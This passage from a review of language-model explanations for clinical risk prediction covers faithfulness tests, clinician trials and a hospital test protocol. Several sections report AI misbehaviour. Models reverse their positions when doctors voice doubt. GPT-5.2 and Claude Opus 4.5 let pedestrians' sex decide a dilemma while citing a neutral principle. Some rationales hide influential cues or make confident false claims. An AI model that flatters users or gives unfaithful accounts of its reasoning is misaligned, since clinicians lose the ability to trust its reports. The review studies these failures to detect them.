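Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, tested a checking loop on a difficult but common problem: patients often lack some of the tests a model was trained on. The model predicts whether people with mild memory and thinking problems will develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years. Kamalov took 307 people with complete records and hid up to four of their tests, including brain scans and spinal fluid results. The model needs a substitute value for each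 hidden test, such as the average result, and SHAP can attribute part of the prediction to that substitute. Depending on the substitute, 12% to 23% of the total attribution went to hidden tests. A language model that described these attributions correctly would cite a scan that the patient never had.

Four language models wrote 51,200 reports from such tables. When the prompt did not point out the missing tests, the three small open-weight models acknowledged only 48% of them. Naming the missing tests in the prompt raised this to 88%.

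The reports also stated whether a missing test would change the estimate, which could help a doctor decide what to order. Without checking, these statements were right in only 27% to 41% of cases. With the loop, accuracy rose to 69% for the open-weight models and 99.9% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. But the checker reran the prediction with the hidden test results and returned the reason for each error, so the 99.9% mainly shows that Claude accepts corrections. This check isn't possible for a real patient who hasn't had the test.

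The loop did not correct wrong directions, because its rules failed to detect most of them. Stronger language models reviewed a sample of the reports and rated 86% to 88% of the open-weight models' statements about direction as correct, with or without the loop. A hospital that uses such a loop should therefore plant some errors and count how many the loop catches.

Readers' judgements cannot replace this comparison. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), four experienced specialists compared pairs of written explanations for 50 episodes of care. They agreed on which was more faithful slightly less often than would be expected by chance (a kappa of −0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

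Quality ratings don't help much either, because a report can score almost as highly without the trained model's reasons as with them. In *Enhancing large language model clinical support information with machine learning risk* (Yeh, Yang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o wrote reports on intensive-care patients and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored them out of 100. With the most elaborate prompt, reports written from the patient's data alone, which could only guess at the trained model's reasons, scored 88.6. Reports that also drew on the model's estimate and SHAP values scored 89.8.

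The safest option is to use software instead of a language model to insert the contributions into fixed sentences, such as "Creatinine is above average and raises the estimate." The text is dull, but this method can't swap "raises" and "lowers". A language model is worth using only if its more readable text helps doctors enough to justify the errors and the checking.

### When the doctor disagrees

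A language model may change its position when a doctor objects, whereas a chart of contributions stays the same. In *A Pilot Study on Doubt Robustness of LLMs in Clinical Prediction Explanation* (2026), language models explained predictions of death in hospital for patients in MIMIC-III and indicated whether they agreed. When the researchers then expressed doubt, models trained to follow instructions frequently reversed their position. Reasoning models were steadier, but their stability was still limited.

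The language models' initial agreement may not have meant much either, since the pilot also suggests that they relied heavily on the prediction they were given. If a doctor says the risk seems too high and the language model agrees, it has only repeated her doubt, and the trained model's estimate hasn't changed. If she suspects the creatinine result is wrong, the system should rerun the trained model with a different value and report the new estimate.

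### Extracting evidence for an additive model

A language model can also work at the other end of the process, by turning notes into facts that a simpler model adds up. McInerney and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *Towards Reducing Diagnostic Errors with Interpretable Risk Prediction*. A language model searches a patient's notes for evidence for or against a diagnosis. A neural additive model then gives each piece of evidence its own score and adds the scores to estimate the risk:

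log-odds = baseline + score of evidence 1 + score of evidence 2 + …

A doctor can see how much each passage contributed and read the passage in the original note, but she can't see why it got its score, because a neural network assigns the score. A regression on extracted facts would show this too, since each fact would have a fixed weight.

Ahmed and colleagues used Llama 3 8B to sort free-text entries into categories, such as the reason for the visit, tobacco use and living situation, then added these categories to the inputs of a regression and an XGBoost model. This raised the regression's AUC from 0.68 to 0.70 and XGBoost's from 0.74 to 0.76. Choosing the regression for its visible weights would therefore have meant an AUC 0.06 lower.

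Llama extracted some kinds of fact much more accurately than others. It correctly classified 95% of entries on alcohol and tobacco, 88% on the reason for the visit, 70% on exercise and 63% on the home environment. Such errors carry over into a regression's estimate. Suppose the regression gives homelessness a weight of 0.7, and the language model marks a patient as homeless because the note mentions a homeless brother. The estimate rises from 20% to 33%. The contribution of 0.7 accurately describes how the regression calculated the estimate, even though the patient isn't homeless.

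| Step | What a doctor can inspect | What she can't |
|---|---|---|
| A language model extracts facts from notes | Each extracted fact, next to the passage it came from | Why the model read the passage that way |
| A regression combines the facts | Every weight and the whole sum | Nothing is hidden |
| XGBoost combines the facts | SHAP values, and the effect of changing a fact and rerunning the model | A short formula, because there isn't one |
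| A language model describes the contributions | Each stated value, direction and rank, next to the table | Why the model chose those words |

A doctor who knows the patient can spot the false entry for homelessness and subtract 0.7. A fact that the language model missed is harder to find, because it has no line in the table. If the note mentions a recent eviction and the language model misses it, only someone who reads the whole note will notice. Hospital staff would have to read a sample of complete notes to learn how often that happens.

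## How do written explanations change clinicians' decisions?

An explanation can improve or worsen doctors' decisions whether or not it matches how the model reached its estimate. To measure the effect, researchers have to compare doctors' decisions on the same cases with and without the explanation. The main danger is overreliance, which means following a model's advice when it is wrong. Ignoring correct advice also harms patients, so a trial has to count both mistakes.

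### Three formats for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, ran a randomised experiment with 101 US radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 published teaching cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, for a total of 2,020 assessments. A control group worked without help. The other three groups saw advice from GPT-4, with its errors left in, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a differential diagnosis (here five possibilities with short justifications, most likely first), or a step-by-step argument for a single diagnosis.

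| Format | GPT-4's first answer correct | Radiologists' gain over no support, in points (95% interval) | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Differential diagnosis | 65% | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges in the last two columns cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations. "Followed" means that the radiologist's diagnosis matched GPT-4's first diagnosis, which could also happen if the radiologist reached it independently.

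Step-by-step explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points over GPT-4's diagnosis alone, though the 95% interval (0.3 to 14.2) only just excludes zero. Spitzer and colleagues think the steps helped radiologists judge when GPT-4 was wrong. Consistent with this, radiologists who saw a differential diagnosis of five options accepted a wrong first answer more than twice as often as the others, perhaps because the list looked complete.

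Radiologists accepted wrong advice about as often when GPT-4 wrote out its steps as when it gave only a diagnosis, so the steps don't seem to have helped them catch more errors. They did follow slightly more of the right advice with the steps, and GPT-4 also gave the right diagnosis more often when it wrote them out. When the diagnosis was right, radiologists followed it 94% of the time if the explanation was wrong and 91% if it was correct. They may have recognised the disease from the image and ignored the text.

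Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the format from the effect of GPT-4's accuracy. The step-by-step format still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. But when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the step-by-step format had no significant effect. They note that this restriction excludes the cases in which support mattered most.

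The rates for wrong advice also come from very few cases, since GPT-4's first answer was wrong in only four to seven of the 20, depending on the format. Some of its mistakes may have been more convincing than others. Still, 63% to 80% is so far above 25% to 31% that the lists probably increased overreliance.

Radiologists also rejected some correct advice. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the four groups, so the radiologists with access to its advice would have scored higher by always accepting its first answer.

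### Lay people and primary care physicians

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the Xu and colleagues who damaged models' written reasoning, compared people with very different amounts of medical knowledge in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. In one experiment, 623 lay people each judged whether 12 photographs of skin showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. An image classifier also made a prediction for each photograph and was right for ten of the 12. Participants saw the classifier's prediction and confidence, either alone or with one of three explanations: a heat map of the regions that influenced the classifier, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a paragraph by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images.

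| What lay people saw | Change in accuracy when the prediction was right | When it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation made lay people follow the classifier more, whether it was right or wrong. Overall, their decisions were more accurate with the explanation than with the prediction alone, because the classifier was right five times out of six. If the effects stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, adding the explanation would improve decisions as long as the classifier was right more than about 58% of the time. That calculation unrealistically treats a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad for the patient.

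Lay people were poor judges of the text's quality. When the prediction was correct, the text's advantage over the other types of explanation was most noticeable where dermatologists had rated the text as low quality. When the prediction was wrong, GPT-4V usually applied real diagnostic criteria to ambiguous features of the skin. For example, it argued that an unusual but harmless mole was cancerous because its two halves did not match. It rarely invented features.

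These numbers come from the preprint. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, gives the effects of the written explanation as about 13% and 21%, which agrees with the preprint.

In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians each named up to three possible diagnoses for 12 photographs of skin diseases. Their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without AI and about 33% with it. Wrong AI predictions hardly changed their accuracy, with or without a written explanation. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians check an explanation against what they already know, while lay people use it to form their opinion.

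This result is weaker evidence than it looks that physicians are more resistant to wrong advice, though they may well be. Wrong advice can lower accuracy only if the physician would otherwise have been right, and these physicians were seldom right on their own. Lay people started at 70%, so their accuracy could fall much further. The physicians also didn't follow a lot of good advice, since the classifier was right about 80% of the time. Some did list its suggestion second or third, and the correct diagnosis was among their three about 60% of the time.

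The team also tested 320 medical students on the same task. Students were more likely than physicians to be what the team calls deferential, meaning they were right only on images the classifier got right. But someone who knows little about skin disease could fit that description without deferring to the classifier, because she would get the other images wrong on her own.

Written explanations helped physicians least, raising their accuracy by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for the prediction alone. In the MIT news article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. This is true on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). Written explanations did clearly improve how well physicians' confidence matched their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without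 AI.

Some participants made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's prediction, while others saw the prediction first. Among physicians who read written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the prediction came first, a larger increase than with any other format. Accuracy was still similar for the two orders by the end of the task, when everyone had seen the same information.

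### Explanations shuffled on purpose

In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) knowingly gave clinicians wrong explanations of a neural network's insulin dose recommendations for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Each explanation was a list, not prose, and showed how much each factor, such as recent blood glucose, had raised or lowered the dose.

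Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases, first by themselves, then with a recommended dose, and then with both the recommended dose and an explanation. Their average distance from an expert panel's dose fell from 1.14 units to 1.01 and then 0.89. The second drop, after the explanation was added, was not statistically significant, and practice could account for some of it because every clinician went through the three conditions in the same order with the same cases. Their confidence rose more clearly, from 7.2 out of 10 to 7.8 and then 8.5.

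The team then shuffled the contributions in ten cases, so that the number for blood glucose might appear next to the patient's age. Experts made sure that none of the shuffled explanations happened to be plausible, and nobody told the clinicians about the shuffling. The benefit of the explanations, measured by a score that combined accuracy and confidence, shrank and in part reversed. The shuffling affected clinicians with one to three years of experience most. This test had only eight clinicians and ten cases, but the result suggests that clinicians responded to the content of the explanations and not merely to their presence.

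The comparison with shuffled explanations does not show that clinicians need faithful ones, because the unshuffled explanations may not have been faithful either. He and colleagues had adjusted their explanation method until experts found its output medically reasonable. In one case, a patient's lunchtime insulin had been cut from six units to three and his glucose after lunch had then risen, which is a reason to raise the dose. The original method showed this combination lowering the recommended dose. After the team added a constraint, the explanation showed it raising the dose, although the network that made the recommendation had not changed. With all the constraints in place, the share of items that experts judged fully correct rose from 52.5% to 74.3%.

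If the network had responded to that combination in the wrong direction, the new explanation hid a fault that the original had revealed. The experiment compared plausible explanations with implausible ones, and clinicians could tell them apart without knowing anything about the network.

### Risk scores in charts and in prose

Trials with risk scores are closer to the question of predicting kidney injury or readmission. Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022), in *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, showed 157 British general practitioners 20 invented patients with possible symptoms of bowel cancer. The doctors estimated each patient's risk and rated how inclined they were to refer them. They then saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise both answers. Their inclination to refer changed 26% of the time, but their decision whether to refer changed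 only 3% of the time.

*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up in which doctors also saw a chart of how much each feature contributed, based on the algorithm's regression coefficients. The chart did not make them trust or use the algorithm more. This result does not count against showing the coefficients, because an explanation should sometimes make a doctor trust an estimate less.

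Rago and colleagues then compared charts with prose for explaining QCancer, a regression tool that estimates the risk of cancer, to 94 lay people and 69 medical students. One explanation was a chart of SHAP values. The other used a simpler measure, how many percentage points the risk would change if one feature took a healthy 40-year-old's value and the rest stayed the same. Participants saw this second explanation either as a chart or as short sentences.

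One invented patient is a 65-year-old woman who smokes heavily and has indigestion, a poor appetite and difficulty swallowing. QCancer puts her risk of stomach or oesophageal cancer at 31.9%. The first two columns below give the content of the sentences, and the third is 31.9% minus each change.

| Feature | Stated effect on the risk | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty swallowing | +30.8 points | 1.1% |
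| Age 65 rather than 40 | +28.7 | 3.2% |
| Indigestion | +22.1 | 9.8% |
| Heavy smoking | +17.7 | 14.2% |
| Loss of appetite | +11.3 | 20.6% |
| Body mass index of 30.6 rather than 25 | −2.2 | 34.1% |

British guidelines set the referral threshold at 3%. Difficulty swallowing is the only entry that, if corrected, would bring this patient's estimated risk below 3%, so a doctor who doubts the record knows which symptom to ask about again.

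The sentences are easy to misread, though. The six effects total 108 points, more than three times the risk they explain, because effects on a risk do not add up in percentage points. Participants chose the meaning of the percentages from four descriptions, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Medical students were right about 39% of the time for the simpler measure and 24% for SHAP. Lay people did little better than chance on either.

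Both groups nevertheless felt they understood the prose better than the SHAP chart. Lay people rated their understanding at 6.6 out of 10 for the prose and 5.6 for the chart, and students rated theirs at 6.7 and 6.2. Lay people also trusted the prose more, but the difference was not significant for students. The study had no prose version of the SHAP values, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the wording from that of the simpler measure behind it. The study also did not include a decision task.

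Ratings of this kind are poor evidence of how explanations affect decisions. Rago and colleagues cite research in which intensive-care doctors' reported understanding of explanations was unrelated to the explanations' effect on their behaviour. The same caution applies to *CHiRPE* (2026), in which clinical experts rated plots combined with a written summary as most interpretable.

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of adding prose to SHAP values in *Quality Without Usefulness*, but their readers were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, assessing forecasts of a household's electricity use. Given the SHAP values and the forecasting model's overall error figures, the readers judged the size of a forecast's error correctly 41.7% of the time, compared with 39.2% when a written explanation was added. The prose did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks, and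 it seemed to make the readers worse at noticing forecasts based on abnormal data. It raised their stated confidence, but a comparison with placebo text suggested that any text would have done so. Language models may not read as doctors do, so these results are only a reason to run the same test with doctors.

### Useful explanations and faithful ones

None of these trials established whether the text was faithful. In the dermatology experiments, it could hardly have been faithful except by chance, because GPT-4V was explaining a prediction that a different network had made. Even so, its paragraphs influenced lay people more than the heat maps, which came from the classifier itself. Spitzer and colleagues had GPT-4 explain its own diagnoses and recorded whether each explanation was correct, but not whether it described what had produced the diagnosis. They acknowledge that unfaithful explanations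 do little to help verify a model's reasoning.

An unfaithful rationale can still be useful if a doctor can check its medical content. Suppose a model recognises a brain abscess from the general look of a scan, then writes that the lesion has a bright rim and a dark centre. The radiologist can look for these features herself. If she finds them, she has a reason to believe the diagnosis, whether or not the model used them, and if she doesn't, she has a reason to doubt it.

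The same explanation misleads her if the model took the diagnosis from a colleague's guess in the referral note without saying so. The rim and the dark centre may both be visible even if the diagnosis is wrong, because some tumours look similar. She would then treat the model's answer as a second opinion when it only repeated her colleague's guess, and she could not tell this from the scan. Trials of this size could easily miss the problem. If 6% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, as Mayne and colleagues found in their prediction test, 20 cases would include only one to three of them.

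Most of the evidence on decisions concerns diagnosis, where there is a right answer and often an image to compare it with. A risk estimate can't be checked against one patient's outcome. If a model puts a woman's risk of kidney injury at 30% and her kidneys recover normally, the estimate may have been right, but so may an estimate of 15%. A doctor would need the outcomes of many similar patients to tell which estimate was more accurate, and at the bedside sees only one.

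A clinician can check that the creatinine is 180 µmol/L, and she knows that a high creatinine raises the risk, but she can't tell from this whether the risk is 15% or 30%. For that, she has to rely on the weight the model gave to creatinine. Checking the medical content of a rationale is therefore less useful for a risk estimate than for a diagnosis. Even if step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists catch wrong diagnoses, it might not help anyone catch a risk estimate that is twice as high as it should be.

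A trial could test whether rationales mislead doctors by putting a false creatinine value, with an error of known size, in some patient records. Doctors would read the model's estimate and rationale, then learn the true value and revise the estimate. Researchers would compare each revision with the model's estimate for the corrected record. A doctor misled by the rationale would adjust the estimate too much or too little, and the size of her error would show how much harm the rationale had done.

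## Which tests should a rationale pass before clinicians rely on it?

A trial with false creatinine values would take up many doctors' time, and a hospital can learn a good deal beforehand by testing the model alone. Some critics think hospitals should instead validate the estimates and do without the reasons.

### Are explanations needed at all?

The case for relying on validation starts with the fact that doctors already use treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and nobody is sure why lithium steadies mood. But convincing explanations have led to harmful treatments. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials proved them wrong. If tested results are more dependable than theories,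 a hospital that chooses a less accurate model because it gives reasons may harm patients for no benefit. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, defend interpretable models against the charge that preferring them to more accurate ones is a "lethal prejudice".

Explanations can also make bad advice more convincing. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* describes computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi's concern that people trust explainable AI more even when it is less accurate. A case in Santa Clara University's *Beyond Explainability* fits this concern. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, suggested a chemotherapy drug for a patient whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. Doctors use that drug only when cancer has spread there, but Watson's output cited a study showing that the drug works.

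Validation measures accuracy across many patients, though, so a good AUC can't help a doctor who doesn't yet suspect that one patient's creatinine result is wrong, or who knows something about the patient that isn't in the record. A faithful rationale could help her decide whether to act on the estimate. If she already knows the result is wrong, she can rerun the model with the right value and needs no rationale. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) argues more broadly that explainable AI is the main protection against a loss of control that clinical validation alone can't prevent.

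Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for using models that people can read directly instead of explaining models they can't. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be equivalent to the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation method is right 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and the user can't tell which.

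Rudin also argues that, when the data are well organised, readable models predict no worse than complicated ones. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Being able to read the results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions significantly. Complicated models also leave more room for clerical errors. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of the inputs, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake.

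*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates Rudin's proposed rule that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. Given the results of Wang and colleagues, a language model that reads tables of intensive-care measurements would probably fail this test, but one that reads notes at a hospital without labelled outcomes might pass.

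Readable models don't remove the need for explanations. *No silver bullet* argues that people who inspect an interpretable model by eye often can't find an explanation that is both correct and free of unnecessary features. For example, age, diabetes and creatinine all contribute to the invented 75-year-old's risk estimate. If the software flags everyone above 10%, the raised creatinine alone would trigger the flag, with a risk of 14%. The contribution table therefore lists more than is needed to explain the flag, although a reader can work this out with a little arithmetic.

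A hospital can also require validation of the rationale itself. Doctors rely on blood tests whose chemistry they can't explain, because laboratories have measured how often the results are wrong. A rationale with a measured error rate could deserve the same limited reliance. If it fails validation, the hospital can leave it out and still show the estimate.

### A test protocol

A hospital's analysts would carry out the steps below in order. They would check the estimate first because a faithful explanation of a bad estimate may help a developer fix the model but gives a doctor nothing to act on.

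| Step | What it detects | What it misses | What a regression scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the model version, prompt and settings | Changes between testing and use | Faults that were there from the start | The published formula fixes everything |
| 2. Check discrimination and calibration | Estimates that rank patients badly or are too high or too low | Whether the reasons are true | It depends on the data, and a regression can fail |
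| 3. Repeat each record | Chance variation in the estimate and the reasons | A false reason that appears every time | No variation |
| 4. Compare stated factors with effective weights | Wrong main factors, directions and sizes | Influences that nobody edited | An exact match in log-odds |
| 5. Measure simulatability gain on similar real patients | Reasons that don't help a reader predict the model | Sound general medicine that would help predict any model | Perfect prediction, for a reader with a calculator |
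| 6. Insert irrelevant or social cues | Influences that the rationale omits | Cues that nobody thought of | No effect, unless the cue is one of its features |
| 7. Report results by patient group | Failures concentrated in a few patients | Groups that are small or unrecorded | Exact contributions in every group, though calibration can differ |
| 8. Repeat after every update | New failures | Changes in the patients between updates | New weights, which readers can compare with the old ones |

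### The version, the estimate and its stability

Fixing the version means recording everything that could change the output: the exact model release, the full prompt, the sampling settings, whether the reasons come before or after the number, and the software that turns the record into text. Rewording a question can also change the answer. Bolla and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini reword each of their exam questions three times, aiming to keep the clinical details the same. Depending on the model, the answer stayed the same for 49% to 90% of the rewordings. One rewording of the question about the newborn with a heart defect changed GPT-4o-mini's answer from a sign of DiGeorge syndrome to a different genetic disorder. Some rewordings may have lost a detail that mattered, so a hospital that repeats this test should have a doctor compare the versions.

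The check on discrimination and calibration needs enough patients who had the outcome. Suppose 20 of 200 test patients developed kidney injury and the model's AUC is 0.80. The 95% interval then runs from about 0.68 to 0.92, so the true value could be mediocre or excellent. With 100 cases among 1,000 patients, the interval narrows to about 0.75 to 0.85. Calibration at high risks needs still more patients. If 50 patients have estimates near 40% and 20 of them develop kidney injury, the true rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 54%.

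To measure stability, analysts send each record to the model perhaps 25 times without changing it, and note the spread of the estimates and how often the rationale gives the same main factor. Suppose the estimates for one patient average 30%, with a standard deviation of four points, and the hospital starts extra monitoring at 25%. In about one run in ten, the estimate would fall below the threshold and the patient would miss the extra monitoring.

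A model's stated reasons can vary much more than its answers when it is asked the same question repeatedly. When Bolla and colleagues asked each question ten times, GPT-4o-mini gave its usual answer 92% of the time, but the lists of key factors from any two runs shared about 13% of their entries. For two of the other models, the overlap was about 3%. Some of the low overlap may come from different wording for the same finding. Still, a doctor who reads a single rationale sees one of several lists the model might have produced.

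Consistent answers are not evidence that a model's stated reasons are faithful. Bolla and colleagues found that the more consistently a model answered a question, the less often deleting a cited concept changed its answer (a rank correlation of −0.47). They suggest that consistent answers may come from stable shortcuts. But part of the correlation could be an artefact of chance variation. If a model changes its answer on 20% of repeat runs, about 20% of deletions will appear to have had an effect even if none did. Analysts should therefore first measure how often the answer changes on repeat runs, then subtract that rate from the rate of change after an edit.

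A regression always returns the same number for the same record, but that number can change when developers rebuild the model on other data, as Riley and Collins showed. The comparable check for a regression is to vary the developers' choices. *Predictability and stability testing to assess clinical decision instrument performance for children* did this for rules used after abdominal injuries, for example by entering a coma score as a number or as a cut-off, and found that many such choices made little difference.

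### Stated factors against effective weights

This step tests whether the patient facts cited in the rationale produced the estimate. Suppose the analysts choose 300 patients and make eight edited copies of each record, each with one factor changed. They change linked entries, such as creatinine and filtration rate, together. Sending the original and the eight copies 25 times each takes 225 requests per patient, or 67,500 in all. Software can send these overnight, without a doctor taking part.

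The analysts then compare the rationale with the effective weights on sign, rank and size. The sign is right if a factor that the rationale says raises the risk does raise the estimate. The rank is right if the factor given as most important has the largest effective weight. The analysts can score size only if the rationale indicates how much a factor contributes. "Mainly because of creatinine" implies that creatinine outweighs the other factors combined, but a plain list implies nothing about proportions. The prompt could require a rough share for each factor, which would make the claims easier to test but might change what the model writes.

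Small differences in rank mean little because, with the same four-point spread as before, the effect of each edit has a standard error of about 1.1 points. The analysts could therefore call a rationale misleading only if another factor moves the estimate at least three points further than the stated main factor does, or if the main factor moves it three points in the wrong direction. For patients at low risk, they should set the margin in log-odds. The failed rationale that named creatinine as the main factor when diabetes mattered far more would clearly count as misleading. With eight factors per patient, chance could still produce a false failure in up to about 3% of patients, so the analysts should rerun every apparent failure before counting it.

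Reviewers can't replace this step by grading the text. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, revised in October 2026, reviews the instruments for scoring such reasoning and rates faithfulness as the dimension they cover worst. It found only one clinical study that had tested faithfulness by intervention, by Afolabi and colleagues. Matton and colleagues and Bolla and colleagues have also run such tests, but on medical exam questions. The review recommends a separate study that changes the input and observes the output, with a graded score instead of a verdict of faithful or unfaithful. It also notes that nobody has yet built a test of this kind for free-text reasoning about long patient records.

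### Predictions for similar patients

Editing one entry at a time can miss the way factors work together. To check for this, readers predict the model's estimate for a second real patient, first without the rationale and then with it. Mayne and colleagues found suitable pairs by sorting numerical features into bands and counting how many features differed between two patients. This worked because their clinical datasets had only a handful of features per patient. In records with 266 features, like those in the intensive-care comparison by Wang and colleagues, almost no two patients would differ in only one or two. A hospital could instead replace a whole group of related entries, such as all the kidney tests, with those of another patient of similar age.

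Readers, including some clinicians, should predict the model's risk estimate as a number rather than as "high" or "low", since a two-category answer can hide a large change. If their predictions are off by an average of 12 points without the rationale and 8 with it, the rationale has cut the average error by a third. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same two-phase design to compare models' own rationales with feature attributions put into words. A hospital could use it to test whether a table of effective weights helps its doctors more than the rationale does.

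Estimating the normalised simulatability gain precisely also takes a large sample. Suppose that, across 300 yes-or-no predictions, adding a rationale corrects 30 wrong ones and makes 12 right ones wrong, which raises accuracy from 80% to 86%. The gain is 0.30, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.5.

Positive results may not carry over to another task. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that explanations from two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, did not help five other models predict the Qwen models' behaviour. After training intended to improve them, the explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones worse, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often false. The paper suggests that its results may differ from Mayne and colleagues' because the studies used different kinds of task. A hospital therefore can't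 rely on a published gain and has to measure whether explanations help on its own task.

### Cues that the rationale should mention

The analysts next add a cue to each record that should not affect the estimate, or whose influence a doctor would want to know about. The cue could be a bed number, a surgeon's guess, the patient's type of insurance or an earlier estimate. They run the model on each record with and without the cue, then count how many patients' estimates changed and how many rationales mention the cue.

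Suppose a surgeon's remark that the risk is "about 5%" moves the estimate by more than three percentage points in 120 of 300 patients, and the rationale mentions the remark in 30 of those 120. The influence is then undisclosed in 75% of the affected patients and 30% of all patients. A hospital needs both figures. Judged by the first alone, a model that is rarely influenced by such cues could look unsafe when it is safe, and a model that is constantly influenced by them would look safer than it is if its rationales mentioned them half the time.

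Evaluators should make the same two counts for social cues. *Beyond Accuracy* tests whether placing a demographic description before a case changes a model's answer, which it describes as a measure of robustness, not faithfulness. A patient's sex or age can be a legitimate reason for a different risk estimate, so this step counts an effect as a failure only if the rationale conceals it.

In one of Mayne and colleagues' moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a self-driving car should continue into four men or swerve into four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Because the stated principle sounded neutral, only the swapped version revealed that the pedestrians' sex had affected the answer.

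If a language model counts the mentions, people must check its counts. The rubric review cites an audit of 21 models used as judges, in which raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than agreement corrected for chance. For example, if 95 of 100 rationales omit the cue, a judge that always answers "not mentioned" is right 95% of the time but finds none of the five mentions.

As models improve, passing this step becomes weaker evidence that a rationale can be trusted. Mayne and colleagues point out that tests based on misleading hints detect nothing once models stop following the hints, although the models may still omit other influences from their explanations. A hospital should choose cues that occur in its own records and add new ones whenever staff notice something odd.

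### How many patients, and what pass mark?

A small test can miss a common fault. If 7% of rationales are misleading, analysts who check 20 patients will find no misleading rationales nearly a quarter of the time. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 5% and n = 59, this chance is just under 5%, so analysts who find no misleading rationales in 59 cases can be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%.

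| Failures found | Patients needed for 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 299 |
| One | 93 | About 470 |

Most tests will find some failures. If 21 of 300 rationales are misleading, the observed rate is 7%, and the 95% Wilson interval is about 4.6% to 10.5%. (Afolabi and colleagues also used the Wilson interval.) If 105 of 1,500 are misleading, the rate is the same but the interval narrows to 5.8% to 8.4%. These calculations assume that the test patients are a random sample of the patients for whom the hospital will use the model. If the analysts choose textbook cases, the test does not measure the failure rate in difficult ones.

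An average can also hide a high failure rate in one group. The 21 failures might include 12 among 30 patients on dialysis and nine among the other 270, which would be rates of 40% and about 3%. A doctor on the kidney ward would then see failures far more often than the overall 7% suggests. Even with no failures among the 30 dialysis patients, their true failure rate could be as high as 9.5%. To get 59 patients from a group that makes up a tenth of the hospital's population, the analysts would need a random sample of about 590, or they could deliberately recruit more from that group.

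Tests should cover clinical groups as well as the usual demographic ones. In Mayne and colleagues' income data, explanations were about 1.4 times as likely to be highly misleading when the two people being compared differed in education, but no more likely when they differed in sex, race or age. The misleading explanations seemed to come more from difficulty in explaining complicated factors than from hiding bias.

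The tests should be repeated with the same care after each model update. Analysts would need about 435 patients per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 10%, if they tested each version on different patients. Using the same patients for both versions makes the comparison more sensitive and shows for which patients the rationale changed. Each round should still include some new patients, because a developer who knows the test cases can tune the model to pass them.

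What failure rate is acceptable is a judgement about harm, which this arithmetic can't settle. Suppose a hospital produces 10,000 estimates a year, and in 2% of cases a doctor doubts the factor that the rationale gives as the main one. If 7% of rationales are misleading and the doubts are unrelated to the failures, a doctor will misjudge what to do with the estimate about 14 times a year, or between nine and 21 times given the interval. The hospital might accept that if the usual result is an unnecessary blood test, but not if it is a patient who goes without monitoring and loses kidney function. Rudin would probably object in principle to a pass mark of this kind, because the doctors in those cases can't tell that the rationale is misleading.

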